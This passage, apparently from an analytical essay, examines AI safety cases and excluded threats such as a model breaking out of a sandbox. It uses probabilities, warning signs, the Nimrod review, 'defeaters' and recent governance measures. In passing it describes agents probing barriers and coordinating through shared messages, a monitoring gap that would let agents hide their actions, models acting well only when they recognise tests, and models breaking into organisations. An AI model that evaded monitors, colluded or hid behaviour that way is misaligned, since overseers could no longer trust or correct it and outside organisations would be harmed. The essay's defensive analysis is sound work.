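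The estimate of 1 in 94,000 averages over the possibility that the model is harmless and the possibility that it is harmful and makes an attempt in 1 run in 100. One confirmed attempt rules out the first possibility. The developer should then expect about 100 attempts a month and, without the barrier, about one more harmful breakout a month than with it. The fallback is therefore to pause the runs rather than recalculate the average.

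Suppose someone gives the agents access to customer records, and a breakout would now cost $500 million instead of $50 million. The break-even likelihood falls to 1 in 250,000, just as it does when the number of runs rises tenfold. Nobody has changed the model, so a team that watches only for new models would miss the increased risk.

### Signs that appear too late

Some signs appear only once the harm has happened. They may help the victims, but they cannot protect anyone from the omission.

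| Sign | When it appears | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An agent looks for a way past the first barrier | Before any harm | High, if monitors read every run |
| Agents leave messages for each other in shared software | Before any harm | High, because cooperation makes a breakout easier |
| Monitors stop reading some runs | Before any harm | High, because a quiet month no longer means much |
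| Unexpected traffic appears beyond the first barrier | During a breakout | Some, if staff can cut the connection within minutes |
| An outside organisation reports a break-in | After the harm | None |
| Stolen data appears for sale | After the harm | None |

The claim "We have had no reported incidents" relies on the last two rows, because it treats the absence of a late sign as evidence that all is well. Even a late sign may never appear. For example, two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

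A developer can see early signs of an excluded behaviour only if its monitors work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A developer can test its own monitors by staging harmless attempts at the behaviour without telling the staff on call, then timing how long they take to pause the runs.

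### What the Nimrod safety case missed

Even with a named reviewer and extensive documentation, a review can fail if everyone involved sets out to confirm what they already believe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, whose project team had accepted it the year before.

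In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who produced that safety case treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The safety case rated a fuel leak in the relevant place as improbable, although the fleet was recording about 40 leaks a year.

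The fire was an accident, so it is not evidence of adversaries' intentions. But relying on 30 years of safe flying is the same reasoning a developer uses when pointing to thousands of runs without an attempt. Some of those years were also less relevant than they seemed, because the air force first equipped Nimrods to refuel in the air in 1982.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also cite a broader criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His criticism is fair for documents that start from the conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

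### Recording the reasons an argument could be wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offer a partial remedy in Assurance 2.0, their approach to assuring critical systems. They ask the people who write a safety case to record defeaters, or reasons the argument could be wrong, next to the claims they threaten. The writers investigate each defeater and either refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a later reviewer can see what people considered and reopen a question if the answer no longer holds.

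One defeater for the second barrier is that the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. The internal check would catch 80% of models that do this, so it reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. Another defeater is that the monitors miss attempts, which a developer could refute by staging some. A third is that agents might work together, a possibility OpenAI left out of its list of risks. A developer who had recorded this possibility would have had reason to take the first message between agents seriously.

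Defeaters make it easier to tell a considered exclusion from an oversight, because they record which objections were raised. But people tend to write down objections to their own case that they can already answer, so it helps if someone else writes them, preferably someone who gains nothing from approval.

### Tying the case to live measurements

A review every six months can miss a change that happens the week after. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking the claims in a safety case to measurements that software collects while the system runs. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software marks every claim that depends on that measurement, and people decide whether to revise the argument or restrict the system. The paper tries the idea on Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattack arguments.

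The second barrier suits this method fairly well. Software can count the runs, check which model and permissions they use, and measure what share the monitors read. It can then alert the owner the day runs pass 31,000 a month, so that a reviewer doesn't have to discover this at the end of the six months.

Continuous monitoring adds computing costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. If an exclusion saves $147,000 a month, a monitoring cost of that size could decide whether the exclusion is worth keeping.

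Choosing what to measure is harder. OpenAI later proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A trigger based on perplexity alone could miss a large improvement in a model's ability to break out.

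No threshold covers the guess that a harmful model has a 50% chance of hiding. Someone still has to reconsider that guess, and people may be less likely to do so when every indicator is green.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 include several parts of such a record. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes them in detail. The safety case for a training run has to cover three safeguards: alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A second member of staff then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance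 reviews.

The most important requirement about assumptions is a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. This works only if someone has already written down what the case depends on, and only if someone makes the finding. An expiry date would catch assumptions that go out of date without any new finding, for instance because the number of runs has grown. The guidelines do make one assumption about intent easier to check. The Indian Express reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which such recognition blocks a run.

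thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good aspirational list but wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This seems right, and it matters especially for exclusions based on intent, because a blocked attempt contradicts "the model will not try" just as much as a successful one. thezvi also worries about the guidelines' habit of enumerating risks.

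OpenAI has done some of this. Before it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which The Straits Times reports OpenAI has fixed. By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It says its safety advisers "may" review these decisions, which is weaker than saying they will.

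Outside assessors have also started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This is a falsifiable assumption about intent, and an outside organisation will check it.

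### What laws and codes require

Few rules in force in late 2026 deal with individual exclusions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Developers who sign it must report, for each model, why they consider its most serious risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Signing the code is voluntary, although developers must still comply with the AI Act behind it.

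California's SB-53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. These requirements cover an exclusion only if the framework contains it, so a company that relies on an unwritten assumption does not have to justify it.

*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, in The Business Times, reports that California's governor also signed two bills on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. California laws normally take effect the following January, so these would mostly matter from 2027. There was still no federal equivalent at the time of signing.

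These rules may also miss much of what happens before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, applies its risk processes to models released to outsiders. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning runs. Neither document might cover a sandboxed test of a finished model, like the ones in the second-barrier example.

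Some companies promise more than the law requires. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, including a review of past decisions, and such a review led it to correct its February rating. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. British nuclear operators' licences require them to review their safety cases periodically, usually every ten years, but AI models change far too quickly for that interval.

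### Whether to publish exclusions

Publishing an exclusion lets people outside the organisation find mistakes in it. For example, a contractor who read Anthropic's February account of who had unfiltered access might have noticed that it left the contractors out.

One objection to publishing the record is that adversaries can read it, including AI models that come across it in training or on the internet. The developer can estimate how much this matters. For the second barrier, publication would have to make an attempt nearly four times as likely to raise the estimate from 1 in 94,000 to the break-even level. If the estimate were 1 in 30,000, an increase of a fifth would be enough. If an exclusion is justified only while it is secret, the record should list secrecy as an assumption and a leak as a sign that the assumption has failed.

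Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because agents that spend days probing a sandbox can discover that it has only one barrier. The attackers of 1973 and 2001 similarly learned their opponents' assumptions by observation.

A compromise is to show the full record to an outside assessor and publish a shorter version. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has useful terms for this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot.

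Critics think the assessors will see too little. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

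The restriction on which staff an assessor can speak to is probably the most damaging one for reviewing exclusions. In early July, some OpenAI leaders had not heard about the agents' message board, and an assessor who spoke only to them would have been told that the sandbox was secure.

The shorter public version could state the excluded adversary, the reason an attempt seems unlikely, the expiry date and the reviewer. It could leave out the alert thresholds and the details of the missing defence, as long as it says that something is missing. SB-53 takes roughly this approach, letting companies redact the documents it covers to protect security or trade secrets. A company must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.
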